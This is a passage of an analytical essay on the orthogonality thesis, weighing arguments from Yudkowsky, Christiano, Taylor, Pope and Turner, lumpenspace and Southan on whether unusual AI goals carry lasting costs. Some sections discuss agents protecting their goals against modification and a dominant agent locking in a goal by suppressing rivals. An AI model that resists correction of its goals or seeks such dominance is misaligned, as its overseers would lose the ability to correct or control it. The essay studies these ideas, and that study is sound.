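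No agent lives in such a world, so the theorem in its plain form shows little about the cost of generality in this one. The result does extend to some narrower collections of problems, which Igel and Toussaint describe in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When the problems in a collection are equally likely, all search algorithms do equally well if and only if the collection is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the options in any of its problems always gives another problem in the collection. Such collections are rare. With three options that each score 0 or 1, there are 8 possible problems and 255 possible collections of them, of which 15, or about 6%, are closed. With four options, the share falls to 0.05%. Igel and Toussaint add that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a collection. For example, shuffling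 all the heights on a map of a mountain range produces noise that doesn't resemble real terrain.

Wolpert uses the uniform assumption to compare algorithms and never meant to recommend it. But he warns that showing the world is not uniform doesn't show which algorithm suits it. When searching for a low point, an algorithm that moves uphill beats one that moves downhill on just as many conceivable landscapes as it loses on. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the real P(f), so someone who favours a general learner has to show that the learner matches it.

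Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to show this by measurement. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Such patterns are rare in random data, where at most one string in about 500,000 has a program 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data, by contrast, are highly compressible, and neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. The researchers arranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays as images and fed them to image-recognition networks. The networks still learned enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their error, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple sequences.

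The same work suggests that flexibility need not take much more data. A practitioner who is unsure which learner suits a problem can train many and keep the one that does best on held-back examples, though it may have done well by luck. With 10,000 held-back examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a single learner's true error exceeds its measured error by at most 1.2 percentage points. For the best of a thousand learners the margin is 2.2 points, and for the best of a million it is 2.9. The margin grows slowly, but training a thousand learners takes a thousand times as much computation as training one.

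That last point matters for an agent with limited computing power, because Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program runs. A program that judges positions in losing chess perfectly can be very short: it plays out every line to the end and checks who wins. But nobody can run it to completion from every position. So even in a world full of regularities, a goal can be simple while good heuristics for it take a lot of computation to find. The evidence from compressible data means the no-free-lunch theorem is not a general reason to expect high costs, but Millidge's first step, that planning takes a lot of computation, does not depend on the theorem.

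Another reason the theorem fits goals badly is that it treats the score as unknown until the algorithm tries an option, whereas an agent that wants paperclips already knows what counts as one. The agent doesn't know which actions lead to paperclips, but that depends on metallurgy, which is the same for every goal. The collection of all possible goals, including those that assign scores to outcomes at random, is closed under permutation. But almost all of those goals would take a vast list to write down, and Bostrom and Armstrong had already set aside goals too unwieldy for an agent to hold.

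A newer case for specialisation relies on limited resources as well as on the theorem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a system that divides a finite amount of energy among more tasks has less for each. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to keep their advantage, because an advance that helps a generalist will usually help a specialist even more.

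Yann LeCun, one of the authors, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns from. But he held that brains and large AI models are still general, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time or memory, so in practice people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, and Hassabis's doesn't specify how much time, memory or data the learning would take.

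If the gap between specialist and generalist lasts, the cost of breadth grows at least in proportion to capability. But a strange goal does not necessarily require breadth, since a factory that makes only paperclips is as specialised as one that makes only cars. The paper's proposal also favours the opposing view. The paper proposes judging AI systems by how quickly they learn new tasks, and recommends giving them generic knowledge and a world model so that they can learn quickly. An agent built this way would have what it needs to take up an unusual goal.

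### Goals as summaries of behaviour

An agent's goal can be easily replaced only if it is a separate part of the agent. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had remarked that some discussions of AI assume a "goal slot", which someone could refill while a separate "goal-achieving engine" stayed the same. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, deny that training produces anything like this, under the heading "Goal slots are expensive". They observe that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, and they quote Millidge on the downsides of flexibility.

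They then go further than Millidge. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an agent learns many heuristics, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that "goal" is merely a convenient summary of the resulting pattern. They contrast this with what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is a real part of an agent that explains its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a view of human minds similar to goal reductionism.

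Belrose and Pope use an imaginary hospital planner to show that even an explicit goal inside a system may explain little of what the system does. A language model suggests N plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and the system picks the safest. The system won't devise an ingenious scheme for avoiding lawsuits, however large N becomes, even though avoiding them seems to be its goal, because all its plans come from a language model that learned from ordinary hospital plans. With a very large N, it is more likely to pick a plan that the second network wrongly rates as safe, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating.

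In the example, the second network is easy to replace, but an unusual goal would still require extra work because the plans come from a source with ordinary habits. Suppose that at each step of a plan, the ordinary choice also suits the unusual goal nine times out of ten. Every step of a 10-step plan then suits the goal about 35% of the time, so the system needs about three attempts to find a good plan. For a 50-step plan, the figure is 0.5%, and the system needs nearly 200 attempts. If more capable agents make longer plans, the goal-specific cost would grow much faster than the general cost. An agent can avoid this by checking each step as it goes, which takes about one extra attempt for every nine steps, so the extra work is proportional to the length of the plan. It can also retrain the source of its plans, which replaces this recurring work with work done in advance.

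Belrose and Pope were writing about whether AI systems will deceive their makers and make no claim about how s(g,k) grows, but their view has a consequence for it. If a goal is only a pattern across many heuristics, then giving a trained agent a new goal means revising those heuristics wherever the two goals call for different behaviour. If that is a tenth of them, an agent with a thousand heuristics has a hundred to revise and an agent with a million has 100,000, so the cost grows in step with capability. On the same view, an agent trained towards the unusual goal from the start should face no special penalty, because training shapes whatever heuristics its data reward.

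The comments on the essay contain two pieces of evidence that revising a goal can be easier than this. The first is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. A small amount of goal-specific experience was enough because nearly all the skill of running and jumping served both goals, though the two goals are closely related. The second is that language models follow instructions they have not seen before, even in languages that their instruction training did not cover. An instruction works rather like a goal slot for the length of a conversation. Wentworth's argument about planners that break problems into parts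 also suggests that capable agents need some such slot for subgoals, whether or not they have one for a final goal.

### Full efficiency in the limit

Arbital let readers record how confident they were in a page's claims, and in December 2015 Christiano saw that some were 99% sure of the orthogonality thesis. He asked in a comment whether the thesis was meant to cover efficient agents or only a dumb search with unlimited computing power (Christiano, 2015). If it covered efficient agents, he wrote, "99% seems clearly crazy". He complained that the page offered no plausible way for the thesis to be false. Yudkowsky replied with his 95% standard, which also required the paperclip maximiser to roughly match other agents in technology, and later wrote that he had not chosen 99% lightly.

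Christiano called his own standard, on which efficiency approaches 1, asymptotic equivalence. In the notation of the cost model, with u for the unusual goal and o for an ordinary one, efficiency is

E(k) = (G(k) + s(o,k)) ÷ (G(k) + s(u,k))

Yudkowsky's standard requires E(k) to be at least 0.95, which allows a penalty of up to 5.3% of what the ordinary agent uses. His standard therefore lets the penalty grow in proportion to the total, as long as it stays within that limit. Christiano's standard requires only that the penalty grow more slowly than the total.

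An agent with a small permanent loss of efficiency meets only Yudkowsky's standard, but Christiano's is not always harder to meet. An agent that uses 110 units of resources where an ordinary agent uses 100 is 91% efficient and fails Yudkowsky's standard. If the extra use stays at 10 units while the total rises to 10,000, the agent becomes 99.9% efficient and meets Christiano's.

Comparing efficiency across goals also requires a common measure, since a number of paperclips can't be compared directly with a number of happy lives. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay on keeping AI systems useful to people as they improve, Christiano suggests comparing agents on subgoals that many different goals share, such as gathering resources. He is also more relaxed about growth in the essay than he was in his comment. He would be happy with a method of control that made future systems 1% harder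 to deploy or took a constant amount of extra work, but unhappy with one whose extra work was large relative to AI research as a whole.

Christiano said that 99% confidence in the thesis would be too high even if it required only 50% efficiency, though he would call that version "very likely". The only robust argument he saw was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, but this doesn't address efficiency. He also thought that human values were much more likely to cause trouble as a goal than paperclips were. He believed that complexity was the main thing that made a goal harder to pursue, and that a strange but simple goal might be easier to pursue than what people ordinarily want.

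### How the cost could keep pace with capability

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what sort of failure he had in mind, and Christiano listed three possibilities in his reply on Arbital. He offered them as examples and thought they mattered less than the general point that nobody really knew what was going on.

One argument is that systems that only want to expand their own influence have an advantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and some of these may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. Keeping them in check takes constant effort. An agent that only wants to grow might avoid that effort by letting competition reshape its character. If the effort required rises with the number of internal processes, s(g,k) rises in proportion to G(k).

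The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar argument about the "compute penalty" of a dumb goal. An agent that wants paperclips has to preserve its concept of a paperclip each time it changes its basic picture of the world, for instance from solid objects to quantum fields. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The essay argues that rivals who value intelligence for its own sake have to do neither, so the cost returns with every such change for as long as the competition lasts. It therefore claims that s(g,k) keeps growing, but gives no rate. Part of the cost is common to all agents, because anyone who builds things must also carry over concepts such as "factory" and "titanium", and a paperclip is only one more, but the cost of resisting change from within is harder to dismiss.

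Christiano next considered agents that learn by pursuing signals from their own senses, as reinforcement learners pursue reward. If the best learning methods all work like this, an agent that cares about something in the outside world may have to use a constant fraction of its resources to redirect those methods toward its goal. The resources used for this would again grow in proportion to G(k). Christiano suspected that this might be the same problem as the first in different words.

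The remaining possibility challenges the chain of subgoals most directly. In Yudkowsky's chain, an agent laying rails hardly ever consults its final goal, but Christiano suggests that this may stop being true at some level of organisation. It may be impossible to aim generic "medium-level" behaviour at an arbitrary goal unless that behaviour already contains the goal. For example, laying rails could be the same task whatever the railway is for, but the foreman who decides which line to build next and when to stop for repairs might need judgement formed by the railway's purpose.

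Such an agent would have to spread copies of its goal through its own workings, and a complicated goal takes up more room. Christiano imagines a system that devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage, or one part in a billion, to its goal. If stating the goal in full takes a million bits, there is room for only one copy per 10^15 bits of the system, or about 125 terabytes. Below that scale, the goal cannot directly inform behaviour. If good decisions require the goal to inform behaviour directly at smaller scales, the agent must devote more of its storage to copies.

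Each part of an agent could store a pointer to one shared description of the goal, which would take less room than storing the description itself. In Christiano's example, the agent wants "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But if the pointer is still longer than a direct statement of the simplest possible goal, an agent with that simplest goal keeps a slight advantage. Looking up the description also uses communication capacity, which the parts of a large system have to share.

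The earlier formula for the extra computation was f × d × N, where f is the fraction of choices checked against the final goal. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect f to be small. Christiano raises the possibility that f never falls below some minimum, because a certain share of choices always belongs to the middle level. The extra computation would then grow in proportion to the number of choices, however small that share is. Whether anyone noticed it would depend only on the size of f and the extra work per check, and neither man estimates them.

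So the price ratio would stay above some fixed level under each of the three possibilities. Christiano is committed only to the claim that these are real possibilities.

### A race with a small handicap

Yudkowsky also asked whether an agent with 95% efficiency would suffer any real disadvantage in a contest for power. Christiano called such a loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and used a toy model of a race between two projects to explain why. He assumed that each project's productivity is log-normal with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is ln 2, or about 0.693.

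The 5% handicap lowers the average logarithm of one project by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. The difference between the two projects has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.980. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the handicapped project is ahead with probability

Φ(ln 0.95 ÷ (√2 × ln 2)) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479

which gives Christiano's figure of 48%. Luck matters so much more than the handicap that the handicap barely shows.

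The handicap shows more clearly once luck averages out. Suppose that each project's overall productivity is the average, on the logarithmic scale, of 100 independent periods. The standard deviation then shrinks by a factor of ten:

| Efficiency of the handicapped project | Chance of being ahead after one period | Chance of being ahead over 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.6% | 46% |
| 95% | 48% | 30% |
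| 90% | 46% | 14% |
| 50% | 24% | practically zero |

Against nine equally matched rivals in a single period, a project with a 5% handicap has about an 8.9% chance of winning instead of 10%, a relative loss of 11%, compared with 4% against a single rival.

The model has one winner and one prize, but in an economy where agents reinvest what they earn, a constant handicap compounds. If one agent's resources grow by 10% a year and another's by 9.5%, the second has about 80% as much as the first after 50 years and 40% as much after 200. In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano considered gaps of this kind between AI systems that serve their users and cheaper ones that do not. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap, through regulation or agreement among developers, but probably could not handle a tenfold gap. He estimated that a tenfold advantage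 in productivity would multiply its owners' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 every decade.

He insisted on asymptotic equivalence even though a permanent loss of 5% would do little harm. He wrote that it is easy to argue carelessly that one approach is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. In his toy race, a project with 10% efficiency still wins about one time in a hundred, but a project with 0.0001% has no chance. Requiring the gap to vanish in the limit forces people to find out where it comes from. He would drop the requirement only if it proved impossible to meet.

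## The view that learning changes the goal

The cost model compares what an agent devotes to a goal g at different levels of capability, which assumes that the agent still has the goal. Someone who studies losing chess for ten years may end up caring about elegant play and hardly at all about losing, and it would then be odd to ask what share of their skill serves the original aim. If becoming more capable regularly changes goals in this way, s(g,k) has no clear meaning at high k, because the agents that started with g no longer pursue it.

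### Between a fixed goal and a single destination

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls her version of this view the obliqueness thesis. The name extends Bostrom's image of two axes. If goals are orthogonal to intelligence, an agent can move up the intelligence axis while its goal stays the same. Taylor contrasts orthogonality with a "diagonal" view, which she associates with the British philosopher Nick Land, on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both because, in her view, more intelligence tends to change what an agent values without leading all agents to the same values. She also doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs and values, with learning changing only the beliefs.

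Circular preferences are a simple example of how learning could change an agent's goal. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can keep offering it the drink it prefers to its current one until it runs out of pennies. A more intelligent agent would notice the problem and drop one of the three preferences, but the preferences themselves don't determine which one. Two agents that started out alike could therefore end up with different, consistent values.

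An agent built from the start to want only paperclips has no such circle to repair. Taylor answers that full consistency takes far more computation than a limited agent has, so simple agents will tend to have muddled values and only very intelligent agents will come close to consistency. This is persuasive for minds that develop with muddled values, as people's do. It is less persuasive for a narrow goal that a designer has written down, because an agent can hold a consistent goal and still be bad at working out which actions would serve it.

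Taylor guesses that goals are about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which would leave little room for unusual ones, while one of her readers guessed 60 degrees. She admits that she can't say exactly what the angle measures.

### Adding the goal to the mind

Taylor reads the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as a claim about the length of computer code. Write L for the length of the shortest program that does a job. Then the strong form becomes

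L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + constant

where the constant covers whatever connects the two parts. On this reading, a designer can take a mind of any given intelligence and add any goal, and the program grows only by the length of the goal.

The sum is too high when the goal can reuse parts of the mind. Taylor imagines a mind that understands the world by building algebraic structures and looking for things that resemble them. If its goal concerns those same structures, the program needs few extra lines, because the mind already contains most of what the goal refers to. Some pairings of mind and goal are therefore shorter than the sum predicts, and in that sense more natural. Other pairings hardly work. Taylor points out that animals incapable of mathematics will not value mathematical beauty, and a contributor to *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* similarly objects that some goals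 do not fit into an overly simple world model.

When a mind is much larger than its goal, stating the goal in the mind's own concepts shortens the whole program only slightly. Suppose the mind takes 10 million bits, and the goal takes 10,000 bits to state from scratch but only 500 using concepts the mind already has. Using those concepts saves 9,500 bits, less than 0.1% of the program. The saving can't exceed the length of the goal stated from scratch, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the program as the mind gets larger. Measured in code, an unusual goal requires only a one-time addition to the program.

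But Taylor also asks which agents are likely to arise, and the 9,500 bits could matter enormously for that question. The usual way of turning code length into probability halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so the agent with the borrowed goal would be 2^9,500 times as likely as the other. Real training does not draw programs at random in this way, although Wentworth's argument about compact solutions suggests that it also favors shorter programs. Code length also leaves out the computation needed to find heuristics for the goal.

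A defender of the strong form could accept all this and treat the sum as an upper limit. With reuse, some goals take fewer bits than the sum and none take more, so an unusual goal would still add no more than the length of its own description. That defence works for a mind with a separate slot for its goal. If a mind's goal is spread across its heuristics, it may be impossible to add a new one by appending a few thousand bits.

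### When the agent's picture of the world changes

In this debate, an ontology is an agent's theory of what exists, and a goal has to refer to something in that theory. Evolution shaped human desires long before anyone knew about atoms, so those desires concern food, company and status, and don't specify what to want in a world of quantum fields. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that their goals have to change as a result.

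The obvious remedy is translation. Let U be the agent's old measure of how good a situation is, and let φ be a rule that turns a description in the new ontology into one in the old. The agent can then score a new description s as

U(φ(s))

and continue as before. This works well if the new theory only adds detail. Someone who learns that paperclips consist of atoms can still count paperclips. More exactly, it works when predicting with the new theory and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then predicting with the old theory.

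A goal does not always translate cleanly into a new physical theory. An agent might want as many paperclips as possible to exist in the universe at a certain moment. In Newton's physics that number is well defined. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. If the agent has factories in several galaxies, the count therefore depends on the observer, and the best plan could depend on which observer's count the agent uses. Taylor calls the adjustment that a translation then needs a "warp". The agent could look for the translation with the least warping, but it would need a way to measure warping, and Taylor thinks choosing one is more like having a preference than discovering a fact.

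Every agent also has to carry over useful concepts such as "factory", but it can test those in practice. If one way of redefining "factory" leads to better predictions and more output, the agent can adopt it and forget the others. It can't test translations of a final goal this way, because each translation of "paperclip" sets its own standard of success. So even if translating takes few resources, the agent may end up wanting something slightly different.

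Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method of translation and, after working on the problem for a long time, doubts that one exists. One critic replied that this is weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved. Another pointed out that someone who sincerely tried to keep making diamonds while becoming much more intelligent could surely do roughly that, even if they had to settle some hard cases about what a diamond is.

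### Beliefs that evidence never settles

Taylor's most technical argument starts from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic may still be unsure whether a 50-digit number is prime. Logical induction, an algorithm MIRI researchers developed, assigns probabilities to such statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market in which programs trade bets on mathematical statements and a theorem prover pays out on the ones it settles. Each bet's price serves as the probability. As more programs join over time, the prices become harder to exploit.

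Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. No payout ever fixes the price of such a statement, so it can settle at different levels in different markets. In that respect the price resembles a value, because two very capable reasoners can permanently disagree about the statement. But the price still shifts as the market brings it into line with the prices of related statements, and nobody can generally know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor therefore sees the price as oblique. She expects that if a designer added a symbol for "how good this outcome is" to the system, the system's judgements about that symbol would drift in the same way, towards whatever was consistent and plausible.

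The drift in this last example comes partly from the designer's setup. A designer could instead define goodness by a fixed formula, so that the system would revise only its beliefs about what the formula gives. Another reader objected that the strong form already allows for undecidable questions. If an undecidable statement affects which action best serves a goal, that difficulty is part of the task, and the strong form denies only that there are difficulties beyond the task.

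Taylor doubts that one can always separate a fixed formula from changing beliefs about it, and gives a small proof that behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. Someone gives carrying an umbrella a score of 6 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and going without one a score of 0 in rain and 8 in sunshine. The expected scores are 5 with the umbrella and 4 without, so they take it. A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. Their expected scores are 3.33 with the umbrella and 2.67 without. Both are two-thirds of the first person's scores, so the second person makes the same choice, and would do so in any other case where the scores change in this way.

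Taylor uses the interchangeability argument against Yudkowsky's alien offer, which replaces an odd goal with an odd belief. A more intelligent person would revise that belief by asking which aliens are honest and what they would count as a paperclip. If beliefs and values are interchangeable as she argues, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake might revise its goal in a similar way. Taylor rightly considers this argument weaker than her argument about consistency. Two agents that an observer cannot tell apart may still respond differently to new evidence.

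### Habits that turn into values

Obliqueness concerns what happens to a goal an agent already has. In 2022, the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward shard theory, which treats learning as a source of new goals.

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby whose brain releases a reward when it tastes juice. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before, such as reaching for juice in view. At first this is only a reflex. As the child learns to predict and plan, the same tendency begins to influence its plans, and it will cross a room or pester a parent to get juice. Pope and Turner call this kind of tendency a shard. An adult has a great many shards, each active in particular circumstances, and a person's values are the combined effect of these shards on their decisions. For the most part, the person ends up wanting things like juice, company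 or a tidy desk rather than the reward signal that produced those wants.

If this is right, there is no sharp line between heuristics and goals. That would explain how a chess player comes to enjoy winning material, which starts as a heuristic for reaching checkmate. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips and spends its first years learning physics, trade and persuasion may come to want those activities for their own sake too. Each convergent skill could become a goal that competes with the original one. This is a problem for the last step of the "paid once" argument, which requires the original goal to survive the learning. The more general learning the argument calls for, the greater the risk that the goal will change.

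The theory also implies that established values have some protection, because once shards influence an agent's plans, they influence its plans about what to learn next. If the agent can foresee that some training would change its early values, it can avoid that training. A parent who loves their children, for example, will refuse a drug that would make them care only about the drug, however rewarding it would be. Experiments on trained networks can show how often early dispositions last.

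### The selection argument

Taylor leaves the direction of change mostly open. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which a writer using the name lumpenspace published on 30 April 2026, builds on her argument and on Land's to claim that the change has a direction. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that a superintelligence need not be kind to people. What it denies is that such an agent is a likely outcome of training, self-modification and competition. It lists five things that a paperclip maximiser has to do:

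- learn enough science, economics and strategy to beat everyone else
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through major changes of ontology
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after finding out that the goal was an accident of training
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend its future against rivals that aim directly at becoming more capable

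Any ambitious agent needs the first, and any agent with rivals needs something like the last, so the extra burden comes mainly from the middle three. The essay argues that an agent which values intelligence for its own sake escapes that burden. Unlike a claw, which is useful in one way of life, intelligence helps an agent adapt to any of them, so over time selection should favour agents that want more intelligence and more options. The essay cites human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and people with those drives invented birth control, built monasteries and became so absorbed in chess that it ruined their lives.

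The human case is ambiguous, as the essay partly acknowledges, because people have kept their sweet tooth and their sex drive. Human behavior is better evidence that goals spread into new areas than that they converge on intelligence. Someone who ruins their life over chess has acquired the kind of unusual goal that, according to the essay, selection should remove.

Lumpenspace regards lock-in as the strongest objection. An agent with a foolish goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress all competition and with it all selection. Lumpenspace replies in the essay that keeping that position would itself be a hard intellectual problem, because the agent would have to watch for novelty, repair itself and police its descendants. In the later discussion, lumpenspace compared such an agent to the British Empire, which dominated its world for a time and then lost out to competitors,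 including parts of itself. But an agent can work hard on those problems for the sake of paperclips. The empire example shows that dominant powers have failed to last, but none of them could inspect and copy their own goals.

The essay also names findings that would count against its view, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, or self-modifying systems protecting arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping their options open. Lumpenspace would also retreat if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments, or if reflection turned out not to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems. If a single dominant agent locked in a thin goal before selection could act, the view would be "much less comforting" even if otherwise correct. The essay sets no thresholds for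 any of these, and one sympathetic reader said they had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on.

### Thinking costs resources too

The selection argument covers what it takes to keep a narrow goal but little of what it takes to be intelligent. Several readers discussed this gap. Every computation uses energy, so selection works against needlessly detailed models of the world and against thinking for longer than a problem requires. An agent that spends a tenth of its energy on thought has to gather 11% more energy than an unthinking rival to have the same amount left for everything else. One reader suggested that the end point could be locust-like swarms of space probes with barely enough intelligence to copy themselves and consume whatever they reach. Another mentioned ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well, and thought that large numbers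 of simple agents that copied and mutated quickly might outcompete very clever ones.

Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing to control the universe, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Others added that thinking often gains more resources than it uses, since the species on Earth that thinks most has gained control of the most resources. Both sides can be right, because intelligence is an advantage while there are new sources of energy for it to unlock, and may stop being one once there are none.

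This counts against valuing intelligence for its own sake in particular. An agent that does so has a reason to keep thinking even when further thought no longer helps, whereas one that values intelligence only as a means will stop. If selection works against waste, it should favour the agent that stops. The essay's argument would then hold only if the burden of keeping a narrow goal exceeded the waste of pursuing intelligence past the point where it is useful, and the essay estimates neither.

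### Does anyone hold the view under attack?

Some critics of the essay complained that nobody believes the claim it argues against. As they understand the thesis, both its weak and strong forms concern what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The strong form is only the claim that the extra difficulty of a goal is proportional to its complexity. Neither form implies that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, which would be plainly false. The critic who explained this most fully was not sure that even the strong form was true, and offered the test case of an agent that fills the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal takes only a few words to state, but a false belief about arithmetic might cause trouble almost anywhere in the agent's reasoning.

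In reply, lumpenspace reported an online poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* had already criticized the same move from claiming that intelligence and strange motives can go together to claiming that we should expect almost no relationship between them. The poll shows that some people read the thesis this way, but not that Bostrom or Yudkowsky did, and both had written explicitly about possible designs.

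Which of these claims deserves the name makes little difference to the cost of an unusual goal. A goal could make an agent almost no harder to design and still put the agent at a disadvantage against rivals, or still be a goal that few agents ever come to have.

### Gandhi and the pill

The standard reply to all these arguments is that a capable agent will protect its goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then kill people, and he judges that outcome by his current values. Philosophers of AI call a goal reflectively stable if an agent that has it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. When Geraschenko complained that the case for orthogonality rested on the vast number of possible minds, Yudkowsky answered that this is only the first of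 six arguments on the Arbital page, which are listed in order of increasing strength. The Gandhi argument comes later in that order.

The example is also an answer to the suggestion that an agent would give up its goal if it learned that the goal was an accident of training. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children for reasons that had nothing to do with love, and they still love them. An agent could likewise accept the history of its goal and see no reason in it to stop wanting paperclips.

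Land changed the example so that the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also alter his values, perhaps radically, in ways he can't predict without taking it. An agent that refuses every such pill keeps its goal but falls behind agents that take them.

An agent that cares only about its goal might even choose to run the risk. Suppose each improvement triples what the agent can achieve but has a 10% chance of replacing its goal with one that is worthless by its present standards. The agent should accept, because the improvement multiplies its expected achievement by 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. It should accept the same offer every time, though the chance that its goal survives is about 35% after ten improvements and 12% after twenty. If each improvement increased what it can achieve by only 5%, it should refuse, because 0.9 × 1.05 is less than 1. So even an agent that reasons perfectly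 about protecting its goal may knowingly let it be replaced, if growth is valuable enough and the risk is hard to remove. It can avoid this only by finding safer ways to improve, and the effort of finding them would be part of its goal-specific cost.

Taylor accepts that there is some pressure towards stability. In logical induction, other traders could profit from prices that moved for no reason, so a system has a motive to keep even its undecidable opinions fairly steady. She thinks this slows change without stopping it. Gandhi's case is also an easy one, because he understands exactly what the pill would do. When an agent's ontology changes, it has no such clear choice between keeping its goal and losing it, because the old wording no longer fits the world and every option revises the goal in some way.

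### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), deny that rationality requires Gandhi's refusal, though the refusal seems obviously rational. Their paper is about instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational in so far as "she adopts suitable means to her ends". Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality, as opposed to ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument that agents will preserve their goals relies on means-rationality alone, because he wants it to apply to agents with any goal.

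In one example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but does not press the button, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall and stops painting. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take a means required by a goal she had at the time, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it.

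The most direct answer came from a critic online, who argued that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that it will stay unpainted unless she goes on wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this argument. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a means that one will need later, but they make an exception where the means is the goal itself, because the eventual failure is no longer a failure by the agent's own standards. The critic replied that neglecting a necessary means is irrational whether or not the agent later regrets the result. The critic's argument seems stronger. If Marian had poured away her only tin of paint on the first day, she would have been irrational that day, and we could explain why without mentioning how she felt on the second.

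Other critics restated the disagreement in terms of which values an agent uses to judge the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, Vₜ the values it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent tries to maximise the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times, and another the sum of Vₜ(sₜ). Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips today and can change its goal tonight:

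| Choice tonight | What happens tomorrow | Total by today's values | Total by each day's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to wanting cakes | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to wanting grains of sand | 1,000 grains | 10 | 1,010 |

The agent that judges the future by today's values keeps its goal, while the one that judges each day by that day's values switches to whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had earlier found something similar for agents that can modify themselves, which resist a change of goal if they evaluate the future by their current goal.

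In the discussion, Southan said that the argument assumed neither kind of agent. Southan claimed only that an agent that abandons a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality, not that agents will do so, and granted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan also found it plausible that AI systems will judge the future by their present values, as people often do, but regarded this as a further assumption about how particular agents work, which Bostrom's argument was not supposed to need.

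One critic thought the paper had separated goals from desires. If someone tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but would not mind if the wish to finish it vanished overnight, it is doubtful that they ever had the goal. Southan accepted that this point needed more work and was writing another paper on it.

Whichever side is right about rationality, the dispute affects which agents would accept disadvantages to keep an unusual goal. An agent that wants there to be paperclips in a thousand years has a reason to keep that goal through everything it learns, despite the disadvantages. If they become too great, an agent that wants only to be making paperclips for as long as it happens to want to can drop the goal, because it has no such reason to keep it.

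## How much of what an agent learns depends on its goal

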